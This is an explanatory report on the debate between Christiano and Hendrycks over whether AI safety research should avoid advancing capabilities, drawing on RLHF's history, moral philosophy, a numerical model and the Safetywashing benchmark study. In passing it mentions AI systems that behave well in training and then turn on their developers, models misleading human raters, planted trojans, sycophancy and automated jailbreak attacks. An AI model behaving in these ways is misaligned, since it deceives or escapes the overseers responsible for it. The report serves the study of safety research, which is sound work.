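# Fixed rules or case-by-case judgement for AI research that may advance capabilities

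## How safety research can advance AI capabilities, and how the dispute began

AI safety research aims to prevent harm from accidents, misuse, and AI systems that pursue goals their developers never intended. Some of this research also makes the systems better at ordinary work. For example, a method that stops a chatbot from confidently stating falsehoods makes it both safer to rely on and a better product. People who worry about catastrophic harm from very capable AI therefore disagree about how safety researchers should choose their projects. Some want a fixed rule against work that makes AI more capable. Others want researchers to weigh each project's likely effect on safety against how much it would speed up AI development.

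General capabilities are abilities that help with most tasks, such as reasoning, planning, prediction and efficient learning. A capability spillover is an increase in general capabilities caused by safety research. Researchers also call this a "capabilities externality", after the economists' term for a side effect that falls on people outside a transaction. Spillovers worry safety researchers because they could make dangerous systems arrive sooner, leaving less time to learn how to control them. A project that helps with control may still do harm overall if it speeds up the arrival of such systems enough.

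The question matters more now that AI systems do part of AI research. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) describe a possible feedback loop in which AI systems produce software improvements that lead to more capable systems, which then find further improvements. They warn that automation could speed up capabilities research more than safety research, because progress in safety is harder to measure, and they leave open whether the net effect would be good or bad.

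### RLHF, the standard example

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. In the usual version for chatbots, people look at several answers to the same request and mark which they prefer. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences, and adjusts the chatbot so that its answers get high scores from the reward model. The reward model saves labour because training needs a great many judgements, and human ones are slow and expensive to collect.

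Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) began as safety work. Paul Christiano, who led much of it at OpenAI, explained his reasons in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He thought the simplest plausible way to make an AI system do what people want was to have people evaluate its actions and to train it on the evaluations. He expected simple versions to run into difficulties, because people find it hard to judge the consequences of an action, and because a system might behave well in training and then turn on its developers too quickly for anyone to correct it. He was interested in solving these problems, for instance by having AI systems help the human judges. But before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train on expensive human judgements at all, so hardly anyone cared about the problems that might follow. Christiano worked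 on RLHF partly to show that such training was feasible.

The first project, in 2017, went better than he had expected. A team under Geoffrey Irving finished OpenAI's first RLHF project on language models in 2019, and colleagues under Ryan Lowe later put the technique into production. That work led to InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that follows instructions. OpenAI then used RLHF in ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022.

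People disagree about how much of ChatGPT's success came from RLHF. A commenter under Christiano's post wrote that RLHF was approximately the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. Christiano replied that head-to-head comparisons between an OpenAI model with RLHF and an earlier one without it suggested a real but modest improvement. He gave more weight to ChatGPT's conversational form and to how easily anyone could try it, and he added that the public had not noticed how good language models already were. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a similar picture in the *Transcript of Sam Altman’s interview touching on AI safety*. He recalled that OpenAI had offered the model behind ChatGPT to outside developers for about ten months, and that he had expected one of them to build a chatbot on it. His account may help explain the timing of the excitement, but it doesn't settle how much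 of the model's usefulness came from human ratings.

### Three different choices

"Safety work that advances capabilities" can describe quite different decisions, and arguments about one often get carried over to another without much thought.

In the first kind of case, a safety researcher picks a project that could also advance capabilities. Christiano's early work on RLHF is an example, as would be research on making image classifiers more reliable or on how language models work internally. The researcher may foresee any gain in capabilities, but the goal is the safety result.

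Researchers may also advance capabilities deliberately in order to study safety. Some failures may appear only in strong models, and the usual example is a model that misleads its human raters. To observe such failures early, a researcher might want to train a bigger model than any yet built. Because the study requires a more capable model, the researcher cannot avoid the gain in capabilities without giving up the study.

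Some companies also build stronger frontier models (models among the most capable in existence) and give safety reasons for doing so. In an interview, Altman argued for putting AI into society very gradually, so that institutions and policy makers could get used to it while the stakes were low, instead of meeting a hugely powerful system all at once. He described the safest world as one with a short wait for artificial general intelligence, followed by a slow takeoff. Executives make these decisions, which involve revenue, rivals and publicity as well as research.

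An argument that RLHF research was worth its side effects does not justify a laboratory's plan to train a larger model. Similarly, the rush of investment after ChatGPT is evidence about a company's decision to release a product at least as much as about the research that came before. RLHF is an awkward case because a safety team developed it and a company then used it to build a mass-market product. Much of the disagreement between Christiano and Dan Hendrycks is about which of those steps deserves the blame.

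### The exchange between Hendrycks and Christiano

In an interview with the journalist Connie Loizos, Sam Altman complained that people treat work on capabilities and work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) as separate directions, one bad and one good. He was answering an audience member's question about the best and worst outcomes. He said "they're almost the same thing" because, in his view, progress on each had helped the other. Andy McKenzie posted the *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety* on 20 January 2023 on LessWrong, a forum where much of the argument about AI risk takes place.

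In a comment, Christiano rejected the remark's suggestion that more capable systems are safer, at least where the danger is a system that tries to cause harm. He argued that the important measure is how safe systems are by the time they reach a given level of capability. In his view, weak systems were never going to kill anyone, so replacing them sooner with strong ones gains nothing. He agreed that smarter systems make fewer blunders, such as crashing a car or accidentally starting a war by misreading a strategic situation, but he thought such blunders were a small part of the potential harm from OpenAI's research. He also agreed that plenty of safety work, including robustness and RLHF, makes AI more useful. Some people in the safety community concluded that this work did more harm than good because delay mattered most. Christiano thought that avoiding such work would mean giving up realistic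 approaches to safety in return for small delays.

Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher and co-founder of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, disagreed with this last point. He replied that researchers did not face so stark a trade-off, because many topics improve safety without improving general capabilities. His examples included most research on adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs designed to fool a model), on trojans (hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model), on detecting anomalies, and on honesty. He accepted that the underlying goal was a better ratio of safety to capabilities, but denied that researchers should make decisions by estimating that ratio. He argued that, given "uncertainty, the large incentives for making models superhuman, motivated reasoning, and competition pressures", they should aim for minimal effects on general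 capabilities. He tied this to a distinction in moral philosophy between what makes an act right and how people should decide what to do.

He also argued, on practical grounds, that safety research needed an explicit, measurable goal if it was to grow to a large number of people. He thought it would not be enough to let researchers pursue particular capabilities whenever they expected these to reduce risk later. He cited InstructGPT as a warning, saying that an alignment team's work on it had brought ChatGPT out much earlier, which had pushed Google to compete harder and drawn billions into the race for general AI. He acknowledged that he might just be unusually averse to risk, and that researchers would not always meet the standard he proposed.

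Christiano doubted that work on the topics on Hendrycks's list had so little effect on capabilities. Unreliable models hold back many applications, so any robustness research that works in practice makes AI products more valuable. Confident falsehoods are a major obstacle to deployment, so progress on honesty has large commercial effects. Interpretability, the study of what models compute internally, often has effects on capabilities well above zero.

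Some of this disagreement is about what words mean. Christiano complained that people used "capabilities" for anything that makes AI more valuable in the short term. Hendrycks answered that he did not equate general capabilities with commercial value. He also counted honesty, which means reporting what the model internally represents, as a safety goal, and accuracy, which means having correct beliefs about the world, as a capability. Hendrycks's definition is narrower, and it answers the objection about honesty. It helps less with InstructGPT, where the harm he described came through products, rivals and investment. His criticism of InstructGPT is still consistent, because his list of general capabilities includes "helpfulness" and "executing clear instructions". Without those two, it would be hard to say what general ability InstructGPT had advanced.

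Christiano also rejected the ratio as a standard. One unit of safety with no gain in capabilities, he wrote, is worse than ten units of safety with one unit of capabilities, if both take similar labour. A ratio gives the opposite ranking, since anything divided by zero spillover beats every finite score. He proposed subtraction:

value = safety progress − X × acceleration of timelines

"Timelines" here means the time until very powerful AI, and X is the rate at which one trades acceleration against safety. If a unit of capabilities brings a unit of acceleration, the larger project in his example is worth 10 − X and the smaller one is worth 1, so the larger project wins whenever X is below 9. The choice then depends on the size of X and how much acceleration a project really causes. Christiano asked for numbers and complained that he had not seen reasonable back-of-the-envelope calculations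 in favour of the emphasis on spillovers. His own rough guess put the acceleration from safety researchers who ignored the issue entirely at under one per cent.

Christiano then brought in deontology, the family of ethical views on which some acts are wrong even when they would produce the best results. He said he was not much inclined to let ends justify means, but the rule against spillovers looked to him like deontology "in a case where most of the good arguments for deontology don't apply". He did not list those arguments. He blamed the stir over ChatGPT on the way OpenAI released it, open to anyone at the company's expense, rather than on InstructGPT. Anthropic, he said, had trained a very similar assistant well before and used it for research without publicity. He thought critics should object to the hype and not to the research that made the product viable.

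Christiano was noticeably more favourable to restraint when the advance in capabilities was deliberate, as with a rule against scaling up models faster in order to study safety problems sooner. He argued that capabilities gain more when researchers aim to advance them than when the gain is a by-product. The work can also wait, because most of the apparent value of doing it today lies in easy early results, which researchers could get later, once stronger models exist anyway. Under a standing ban on projects with spillovers, by contrast, nobody would ever get the easy results in many areas. While they wait for stronger models, safety researchers could do what works at the present scale, design experiments that detect problems faster, and prepare for the models to come. Christiano called the matter complicated and said it wasn't close to a slam dunk, but he found the counterarguments from OpenAI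 and Anthropic unpersuasive.

### Hendrycks's argument, step by step

Hendrycks packed his four reasons into one sentence. Spelled out, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. The standard for good safety research is how much it improves safety relative to capabilities.
2. Nobody can predict with much confidence what a given project will do to either.
3. Researchers and their employers stand to gain a great deal from stronger models.
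4. People who want a certain conclusion tend to weigh the evidence unevenly in its favour, often without noticing. This is motivated reasoning.
5. Competing developers feel pressure to move faster or take less care, because a rival might get ahead.
6. So researchers who judge project by project will often be wrong, and their mistakes will lean towards approving work with spillovers (from 2 to 5).
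7. Researchers can measure whether a project raises general capabilities, and plenty of valuable safety research does not raise them.
8. Where people apply a standard badly, they should adopt whichever policy brings them closest to meeting it.

Conclusion: safety research should aim, measurably, to add nothing to general capabilities.

Premises 6 and 8 were implicit in the thread, but the conclusion doesn't follow without them. Christiano objects mostly to premise 1, where he would replace the ratio with a difference, and to premise 7, because he thinks the rule excludes too much worthwhile research. He also thinks the mistakes in premise 6 would do little harm, because the spillovers are small. He said very little about premises 3 and 4, and asking for quantitative estimates does not answer them, because the people making the estimates would often be the ones who want to do the project.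 He came closest to conceding the point when he said, in discussing scaling, that researchers have "a systematic incentive to overvalue being the first person" to pick the low-hanging fruit.

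## The standard for judging an action and the method for choosing it

Hendrycks thinks the best safety research is whatever improves safety most relative to capabilities, but he tells researchers not to choose their projects by that measure. This advice would contradict itself if the standard for judging an action always had to be the method for choosing it. Moral philosophers distinguish between a criterion of rightness, which is the standard that determines which actions are right or best, and a decision procedure, which is the method a person uses to choose.

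Railton's *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984) describes a tennis player so obsessed with winning that he plays below his best. A professional advises him to become absorbed in the game itself and think less about his performance. The player still wants to win, and he would drop the advice if his game got worse, but he plays better when he isn't thinking about winning.

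The dispute over safety research is between two decision procedures, Hendrycks's minimal-spillover rule and case-by-case judgement, which weighs each project's safety benefit against its spillover. Two people could agree completely about which projects are good and still disagree about which procedure would identify more of them.

### How philosophers came to separate the two

The distinction grew out of an argument over act utilitarianism, the theory that an act is right if and only if it does at least as much good as any alternative. Critics objected that nobody could live by the theory. In *Act-utilitarianism*, Bales (1971) answered that they had confused an account of "right-making characteristics", the features that make acts right, with a decision-making procedure. The Polish version, *Czego należy oczekiwać od utylitaryzmu czynów?* (1973; "What do we expect of act-utilitarianism?"),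 works through several objections.

Comparing the results of every option before acting takes time, and somebody who stops to compare the results of rescuing a drowning man with those of leaving him has, in effect, left him. It also leads to a regress. A person choosing between acts A and B could also choose to calculate, which makes calculating a third option, C. Whether to calculate about A, B and C is then another option, and so on without end. The philosopher Richard Brandt gave a different kind of case, about a Frenchman living in wartime England. The government has asked people to save gas and electricity by heating their rooms to no more than 50°F. The Frenchman reasons that nearly everyone will comply, so he can heat his own room to 70°F and be more comfortable without harming the war effort, but if everyone reasoned this way, England would lose the war.

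Bales replied that such objections show, at most, that weighing up consequences is a bad method for choosing acts. They leave open whether good consequences are what make an act right. He compared the theory to physics. A man in a burning building who stops to calculate whether a jump from the first floor would kill him will die in the flames, but nobody concludes that Newton's laws are useless. Similarly, a true account of what makes acts right would let people judge a rule or policy by whether its acceptance increased the number of right acts. Bales did not claim that act utilitarianism was true, and he admitted that he had no way to identify the best act in every case. He advised looking at which approaches had worked in similar situations. The last premise of Hendrycks's argument, about people who apply a standard badly, relies on much the same idea.

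Railton gave the distinction its best-known form in his work on consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts by their results. Subjective consequentialism, as he defines it, requires people to try to work out which available act would do the most good whenever they face a choice, and then to try to do it. Objective consequentialism is only a criterion: the right act is the one that would in fact do the most good, however the person chose it. His "sophisticated consequentialist" is committed to the objective standard but not to any particular way of deciding.

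Such a person might cultivate a habit of helping at once in emergencies. The habit will sometimes lead to mistakes that a moment's thought would have revealed. Railton thinks it may still be right to acquire it, because without it the person would act rightly even less often, and nobody can train a habit to switch on only when speed is best. But an act can still be wrong when it comes from the best disposition a person could have. By the same reasoning, a researcher who follows the minimal-spillover rule will sometimes make the mistake of turning down a project that would have reduced the risk from AI, even though the rule may be the best policy available.

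The distinction between the standard for judging an action and the method for choosing it shows that Hendrycks's position is coherent, but it does not yet support the rule. It would also be compatible with a finding that careful project-by-project estimates work best. Railton thinks that which procedure people should use, and when, is an empirical question, and that a consequentialist who recommended one procedure regardless of its consequences would be contradicting himself.

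Hare (1981) described the same structure as two levels of moral thinking. At the intuitive level, people act on general principles, which they mostly learned while growing up. At the critical level, they reason as utilitarians, with impartial sympathy for everyone affected, to select those principles and settle conflicts between them. He imagined an "archangel" who thinks only critically and a "prole" who thinks only intuitively, with real people in between. Eggleston (2014), in *Act utilitarianism*, groups Hare's and Railton's views as "indirect utilitarianism".

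Hare's levels help with a part of the exchange in which Christiano and Hendrycks seem to be addressing different questions. Christiano asked for rough calculations in support of the emphasis on spillovers. He was asking about the policy, and choosing a policy is a task for the critical level, where Hendrycks has to weigh consequences like anyone else, even though the rule is meant to replace calculation in individual cases. Hendrycks has one advantage at the critical level, because people with no project of their own awaiting approval can estimate how a rule would perform across hundreds of projects. Their estimate is less exposed to motivated reasoning than one a researcher makes about her own next paper.

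### Which reasons for rules carry over to research

Consequentialists have a standard list of reasons not to calculate in daily life. In *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, Hooker (2020) uses his version of the list to argue against the procedure of always choosing the act with the highest expected value. To find an act's expected value, one multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results. In his example, an act with a 40 per cent chance of an outcome worth +5 and a 60 per cent chance of one worth −3 has an expected value of 2 − 1.8, or 0.2.

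Hooker thinks expected-value calculation faces several problems, each enough to rule it out as an everyday procedure, and he reports that nearly all consequentialists accept this conclusion. People may not know all their options, or what could follow from each, how likely those results are, or how good or bad they would be. Finding out also takes time and effort. Hooker imagines walking to work for months while deciding between two cheap bicycles, which loses more time than the better bicycle could ever save. People also make mistakes, especially in a hurry, and they underestimate the harm to others of acts that benefit themselves. They also need assurance about one another. If everyone knew that others would lie, steal or break promises whenever their biased calculations supported it, people would spend much of their effort protecting themselves and would hardly cooperate.

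The list applies only partly to research. Haste hardly matters, because a safety project usually takes months and a researcher can spend several days deciding whether to start it. For the same reason, the effort of calculating is small compared with what is at stake. Ignorance and bias do apply, and they correspond to three of Hendrycks's four reasons: uncertainty, incentives and motivated reasoning. His remaining reason, competition, partly resembles the need for assurance, because rivals cannot rely much on a laboratory's promise of restraint if the laboratory makes exceptions whenever its own estimates favour them.

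People also have long experience of societies with and without the rules Hooker has in mind, which forbid such things as assault, theft, lying and breaking promises. A defender of common-sense morality therefore has plenty of evidence when Bales advises people to look at what has worked in situations of the same kind. Nobody has comparable experience of a research field that kept its spillovers to a minimum, so a defender of the minimal-spillover rule has to argue from a model of how researchers go wrong.

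### Rule consequentialism and deontology

Two other moral views could lead a researcher to refuse the same projects, and they are easy to mistake for the one Hendrycks relies on.

Rule consequentialism makes rules part of the standard for judging an action. In Hooker's formulation, an act is morally permissible if the rules with the best consequences permit it. Railton finds this view untenable because it could require an act that fits the best possible set of rules even when other people's failure to follow those rules would make the act disastrous. Deontologists, unlike rule consequentialists, don't require a rule to be justified by its consequences.

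Suppose a researcher knew for certain that a project with a small capabilities spillover would prevent a catastrophe. On the indirect view, doing the project would be right, and the rule against it would be a useful guide that failed in this case. A rule consequentialist would call the project wrong if the best rules forbade it and made no exception for such emergencies. A deontologist who thought it wrong in itself to advance dangerous technology might refuse even if refusing meant the catastrophe would happen.

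Hendrycks defends his rule entirely by its expected results, so his argument isn't deontological in this sense. Christiano's complaint about deontology is still relevant, because some good arguments for behaving like a deontologist are also about results, namely bias, error and the value of being predictable. Christiano would need to show that those arguments fail for research with spillovers.

### The charge of rule worship

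If a rule is only a means to good results, it seems odd to keep it when breaking it would do better. Smart (1956) made this objection to rule utilitarianism in *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism*. He called the rule version "restricted" and the act version, which he defended, "extreme". He imagines a rule R that gives the best possible results in 99 per cent of cases, and so is clearly a good rule of thumb. But suppose a person has worked out the consequences in a particular case, fully trusts that the calculation is impartial, and knows that breaking R would do more good. Smart wrote that obeying R anyway would be "superstitious rule-worship". He later made the same charge against deontology in *Utilitarianism For and Against* (1973), written with Bernard Williams.

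Smart's illustration adapts John Stuart Mill's comparison of moral rules to the nautical almanac, whose tables save sailors from doing the astronomy themselves. In Smart's version, the almanac gives the right position only 99 per cent of the time, while a long direct calculation always gives it. It would be sensible for sailors in a hurry to use the almanac, but absurd for a sailor who had done the full calculation to ignore it because the almanac disagreed.

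Smart then added a qualification that is important to the dispute about research. A sailor who is likely enough to make mistakes in the direct calculation may do better to use the almanac, even though he knows it is sometimes wrong. Smart compared him to a utilitarian who keeps a conventional rule because personal bias has probably distorted his calculations. His example was an unhappily married man considering divorce, who will probably exaggerate his own unhappiness and underestimate the harm to his children. Smart thought the man would be more likely to reach the correct utilitarian answer by trusting ordinary morality than by attempting the utilitarian reasoning himself.

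So the charge does not apply to a researcher who follows the minimal-spillover rule because she distrusts her own estimates. Smart's sailor knows that his calculation is right, but a researcher who wants to do a project will often merely feel sure of hers, and that feeling is poor evidence because motivated reasoning also produces it. If she sets the rule aside whenever she feels sure, it does not protect her in the cases for which she adopted it.

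Smart's concession also raises a problem for the rule. He says people have no good reason to keep a rule once they have "weighed in the balance" their fallibility and bias and still conclude that they should break it. They could account for these flaws with a raised bar, which allows a project with spillovers only if its estimated net benefit exceeds a set margin. A researcher who knows that she tends to overrate her own projects, for example, might approve only those that look very good. If a raised bar works, a complete ban rejects good projects unnecessarily. Railton's warning against "decision procedure worship" applies to people who keep a ban without asking whether something less strict would do better, and also to people who insist on weighing every project when their weighing has a poor record.

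A field might still have reason to honour people who keep a rule when doing so causes harm. Smart imagines a man who, in 1938, rescues a stranger drowning in a river near Berchtesgaden, and the stranger turns out to be Hitler. The rescue was wrong by the utilitarian standard, but Smart would praise the rescuer because praise strengthens a disposition that usually does good. Hendrycks wanted the field to give researchers stronger incentives to keep spillovers small. That proposal is about what to reward, so a person could accept it and still think that some of the refused projects were worth doing.

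### A worked model of judgement and a ban

Whether a ban, a raised bar or free judgement works best depends on a few quantities. A small model, made for this report with invented numbers, illustrates how they interact.

A researcher considers a series of projects with spillovers. Each project's true net value V is its safety benefit minus the harm from its spillover, compared with the next-best project she could do without a spillover. Under a ban she always does the next-best project, so the ban has a value of 0. Across the projects with spillovers, V follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ.

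She cannot observe V. She sees only an estimate, X:

X = V + b + noise

(This X is not the X in Christiano's formula.) The bias b is a systematic error in the project's favour. The noise is random error, normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation τ. Under case-by-case judgement, she goes ahead whenever X is positive.

Write m = μ + b for the average estimate and s² = σ² + τ² for the variance of the estimates. Someone who knew all these quantities and saw an estimate X would expect the project's true value to be μ + (σ²/s²)(X − m). The estimate therefore deserves only partial belief, and it deserves less the noisier it is. Averaging this expected value over all projects, and counting 0 for those she turns down, gives

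value of judgement = μΦ(m/s) + (σ²/s)φ(m/s)

Here φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, so Φ(m/s) is the share of projects she approves. The first term is what she would get by approving that share at random. The second is what she gains from having some information about which projects are better.

Setting σ = 1 makes the spread of true values the unit of measurement. The "bar" is the level an estimate must exceed.

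| Average value μ | Noise τ | Bias b | Bar | Share approved | Value per project considered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16% | +0.083 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 24% | −0.020 |
| −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% | −0.218 |
| −1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 8% | +0.025 |
| −1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 50% | −0.218 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 76% | +0.220 |

With an average value of −1, most projects with spillovers do harm, but about one in six is still worth doing. A perfect judge would approve exactly those and gain 0.083 per project considered. Noise alone can eliminate this gain because, when most projects are bad, many that look good are bad ones whose value was overestimated. Once τ passes about 0.88, an unbiased researcher does worse than a ban. With a bias of 1 and noise of 1, she approves half of all projects and loses 0.218 per project considered.

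The last row keeps the same noise and bias but raises the average value from −1 to 0. Judgement now gains 0.220 per project, which a ban would forgo. If the average, μ, is zero or positive, the first term of the formula cannot be negative and the second is always positive, so judgement does better than a ban however noisy or biased it is. In the extreme case, a researcher so biased that she approves every project gains the average value. With noise and bias both at 1, a ban does better only if the average is below about −0.38.

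Uncertainty (τ), incentives and motivated reasoning (both b) therefore cannot justify a ban unless the average project with a spillover is also worse than its alternative. Two claims in the exchange bear on that average, μ. Christiano's guess that careless safety researchers would speed up progress by less than one per cent implies a higher μ, because the harm from spillovers would be small. Hendrycks's claim that plenty of valuable safety research has no spillovers implies a lower μ, because V measures a project against the next-best thing the researcher could do. If good alternatives are plentiful, a project can be helpful in itself and still have a negative V.

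The raised bar does well in the fourth row. For any values of the four quantities, the best bar is b − μτ²/σ². The b term cancels the bias, and the other term corrects for noise when the average project is bad. With μ = −1 and noise and bias both 1, the best bar is 2. The researcher then approves only 8 per cent of projects and gains 0.025, less than a third of what perfect judgement would achieve. If she knows all four quantities, a bar set this way always beats a ban, however large the bias, because she approves only projects with a positive expected value.

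If she misjudges her bias, the bar can fail badly. If she sets the bar at 2 because she thinks her bias is 1, but it is actually 3, she again approves half of all projects and loses 0.218, the same as with a bias of 1 and no raised bar. The bar of 2 does worse than a ban once her true bias exceeds about 1.8. The possible loss is almost nine times the possible gain, so if she thinks there is an 11 per cent chance that her bias is 3 and otherwise trusts her figure of 1, she should prefer the ban to this bar. A bar of 4 would produce a gain under either bias, but if her bias is 1, it lets through only about one project in 400 and is hard to tell apart from a ban in practice.

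### What the model assumes

The normal distribution makes extreme projects rare. These figures therefore understate the loss from a ban if a few projects bring most of the benefit in safety research and people can recognise them, and overstate it if a few spillovers do most of the harm and look ordinary beforehand.

The model also assumes that projects are independent, so a mistake about one doesn't make a mistake about the next more likely. But researchers who share a theory of how AI will develop are likely to share its mistakes, so a whole field can approve the wrong projects at once. Shared mistakes don't change the average result, but they make very bad outcomes more likely, which matters to anyone as averse to risk as Hendrycks says he may be. The assumption also excludes spillovers that build on one another.

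The model also leaves out how other people react. A rival might copy a result or speed up because of it, or might have produced the same result a few months later anyway. Exceptions can also spread. Smart discusses a man who waters his garden during a drought despite an official ban, reasoning that his share of the water is negligible. Smart notes that such offences are usually discovered, because a green garden stands out among brown ones, and that the man also weakens his own respect for law and order. A well-known researcher who makes an exception for her own project may likewise find the rule harder to keep next time, and colleagues who see the exception may make their own, effects that the value of the project alone doesn't include.

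Finally, the model assumes that people obey the ban. The ban is worth 0 only if researchers can tell which projects have spillovers and turn them down. A researcher who badly wants to do a project may persuade herself that it has no spillover, and then the bias she hoped to escape by adopting a rule affects how she applies the rule.

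## The rule against spillovers and how compliance is measured

Hendrycks thinks researchers can use measurements to tell which projects have spillovers. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) explains how, and gives a weaker and a stronger version of the rule. Under the weaker version, safety researchers should improve the balance between safety and general capabilities, so that safety gains more than it would have anyway as models got better. Under the stronger version, meant for people who want to be more cautious, they should avoid adding to general capabilities at all. This is the minimal-spillover rule that Hendrycks defended against Christiano in January 2023.

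Both versions address the same problem. More capable models often do better on safety tests even when nobody has worked on safety. For instance, pretraining, which means training a model on a large general dataset before training it for a particular task, improves both accuracy and several measures of robustness. A higher safety score therefore doesn't show that a project improved safety more than ordinary progress would have.

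Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend that researchers first measure how much a method improves a safety metric, such as accuracy on inputs designed to fool the model. To check whether the method could also raise general capabilities, researchers then measure its effect on metrics that tend to correlate with them, such as scores in Atari video games or accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

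One example is anomaly detection, which means spotting inputs unlike those a model was trained to handle. The usual metric, AUROC, is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen anomaly as stranger than a randomly chosen ordinary input. Guessing gives 50 per cent. In a plot of AUROC against accuracy for image classifiers, the more accurate classifiers generally detected anomalies better, so a researcher could improve detection by training a better classifier. But some methods raised detection well above the trend with little effect on accuracy. On the trend line, even perfect accuracy corresponds to an AUROC of only about 88 per cent, so better classifiers alone would not solve the problem.

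A method can pass the weaker version of the rule and fail the stronger one. Suppose each extra point of accuracy along the trend brings one extra point of AUROC. A method that adds two points of accuracy and six of AUROC passes the weaker version, because the trend predicts an AUROC gain of only two, but it fails the stronger one. Christiano's example of ten units of safety for one unit of capabilities would also pass the weaker version wherever ordinary progress brings fewer than ten units of safety per unit of capabilities, so his example is an objection to the stronger version.

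Some researchers object that they need more capable models to study certain long-term problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many important and neglected problems don't require them, and that safety researchers can use stronger models once the rest of the field has built them. The rule's proponents allow that there might be more reason to accept gains in capabilities if safety progress ever became impossible without them. They did not think that point had come, and they rejected working on general capabilities for years in order to begin on a safety problem. Somebody would still have to decide when this exception applied, with the same risk of bias as in any other case-by-case decision.

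### Measuring whole benchmarks

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea from single methods to the benchmarks, or standard tests, that the field uses to track its progress. Hendrycks proposed the study and co-wrote it. The title refers to presenting gains in capabilities as progress on safety.

They began with 12 capabilities benchmarks, on subjects such as school mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning, and put the results in a matrix B, where Bᵢⱼ is the score of model i on benchmark j. They rescaled the scores on each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, which stops a benchmark with widely spread scores from dominating the rest.

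They then reduced each row to one number with principal component analysis. This technique finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. The weights form a vector called the first principal component, or PC₁, and a model's capabilities score is its row multiplied by those weights:

capabilities scoreᵢ = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

Ren and colleagues did this separately for 27 base models, which had only general training, and 26 chat models, which were also trained to follow instructions. This one number accounted for 78.3 per cent of the variation in scores among the base models and 70.8 per cent among the chat models, so a model that did well on one test usually did well on the others.

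Finally, they ran the same models on safety benchmarks, arranged so that a higher score always meant a safer model, and calculated the Spearman correlation between safety and capabilities. Spearman's measure uses only the order of the models. With n models and no ties, it is

1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models come in the same order on both lists except that the top two swap places, Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 90 per cent. Identical orders give 100 per cent and reversed orders give −100 per cent.

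For comparison, the capabilities benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40 per cent as low. Some of their results for chat models were:

| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
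| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Good answers in conversation, as graded by a language model | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes against another anonymous model | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating people alike across age, gender and race | 33.2% |
| GCG | Resisting automatically generated attacks on a model's safeguards | −28.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |
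| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks tracked capabilities closely. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena are the most relevant to the argument about RLHF, because they test how well a model gives people the answers they prefer. Ren and colleagues concluded that a company could raise its scores on such tests without making its models safer.

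The evidence is weaker for Chatbot Arena than for MT-Bench. Its correlation of 62.1 per cent is a little below the average among the capabilities benchmarks and is based on only 26 models. Treating the models as independent gives a rough 95 per cent interval from 30 to 82 per cent, which includes values that count as low in the study. The uncertainty is probably greater, since several models belong to the same families.

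The figures also come from models released in 2024 or earlier, and such correlations can change. ANLI is a set of language questions chosen because they fooled the best models of the time. By 2024 its correlation with capabilities was 81.5 per cent, though Ren and colleagues think it may have measured something more distinctive in older models. They advise developers to recheck the correlations as training methods change.

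The study gives some support to Hendrycks's distrust of researchers' judgement. For most areas, it sets out plausible arguments for and against counting the work as safety research, then shows that these arguments poorly predict the correlations. Hendrycks recommends machine ethics, the attempt to make AI systems behave morally, as one of the areas where he thinks researchers can avoid spillovers. Yet ETHICS, a benchmark he helped create, ranks models much as a capabilities test does. Measurement would have corrected a wrong guess only after the benchmark existed and people had run models on it, so a researcher choosing her next project still has to guess.

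### What a correlation leaves open

The correlations show that more capable models score higher on certain safety tests. A spillover is an effect in the opposite direction, where work on safety improves capabilities. Hendrycks distinguishes the two in Pragmatic AI Safety, a series of forum posts he co-wrote. For each research area, the post on open problems considers how much progress in general capabilities would help with the problem and, separately, how much progress on the problem would help general capabilities.

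The Safetywashing method addresses only whether larger models will fix a safety problem anyway. If they will, safety researchers may do more good elsewhere, and Ren and colleagues recommend choosing problems that will persist as models grow. But work on a problem that larger models will fix doesn't necessarily advance capabilities.

Calibration is a case where a high correlation comes with no spillover. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70 per cent of the time when it claims to be 70 per cent confident. One common measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the model's stated probability and what turned out to be true, so lower is better. In its simplest form it splits into two parts:

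Brier score = average of (a − c)² + average of a(1 − a)

Here c is the stated confidence and a is how often the model is right when it states that confidence. The first part is calibration error, and the second shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. A model that always claims 90 per cent confidence but is right 70 per cent of the time scores 0.04 + 0.21, or 0.25. Teaching it to claim 70 per cent removes the calibration error and lowers the score to 0.21. A more accurate model that claims 90 per cent and is right 90 per cent of the time scores 0.09.

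Models' Brier scores differ mainly because their accuracy differs. Across chat models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 95.5 per cent between good Brier scores and accuracy on a broad test of knowledge. When they measured calibration error alone, the correlation with accuracy fell to 20.1 per cent. A researcher can still improve a fixed model's Brier score by correcting its stated confidence, which doesn't make the model more accurate.

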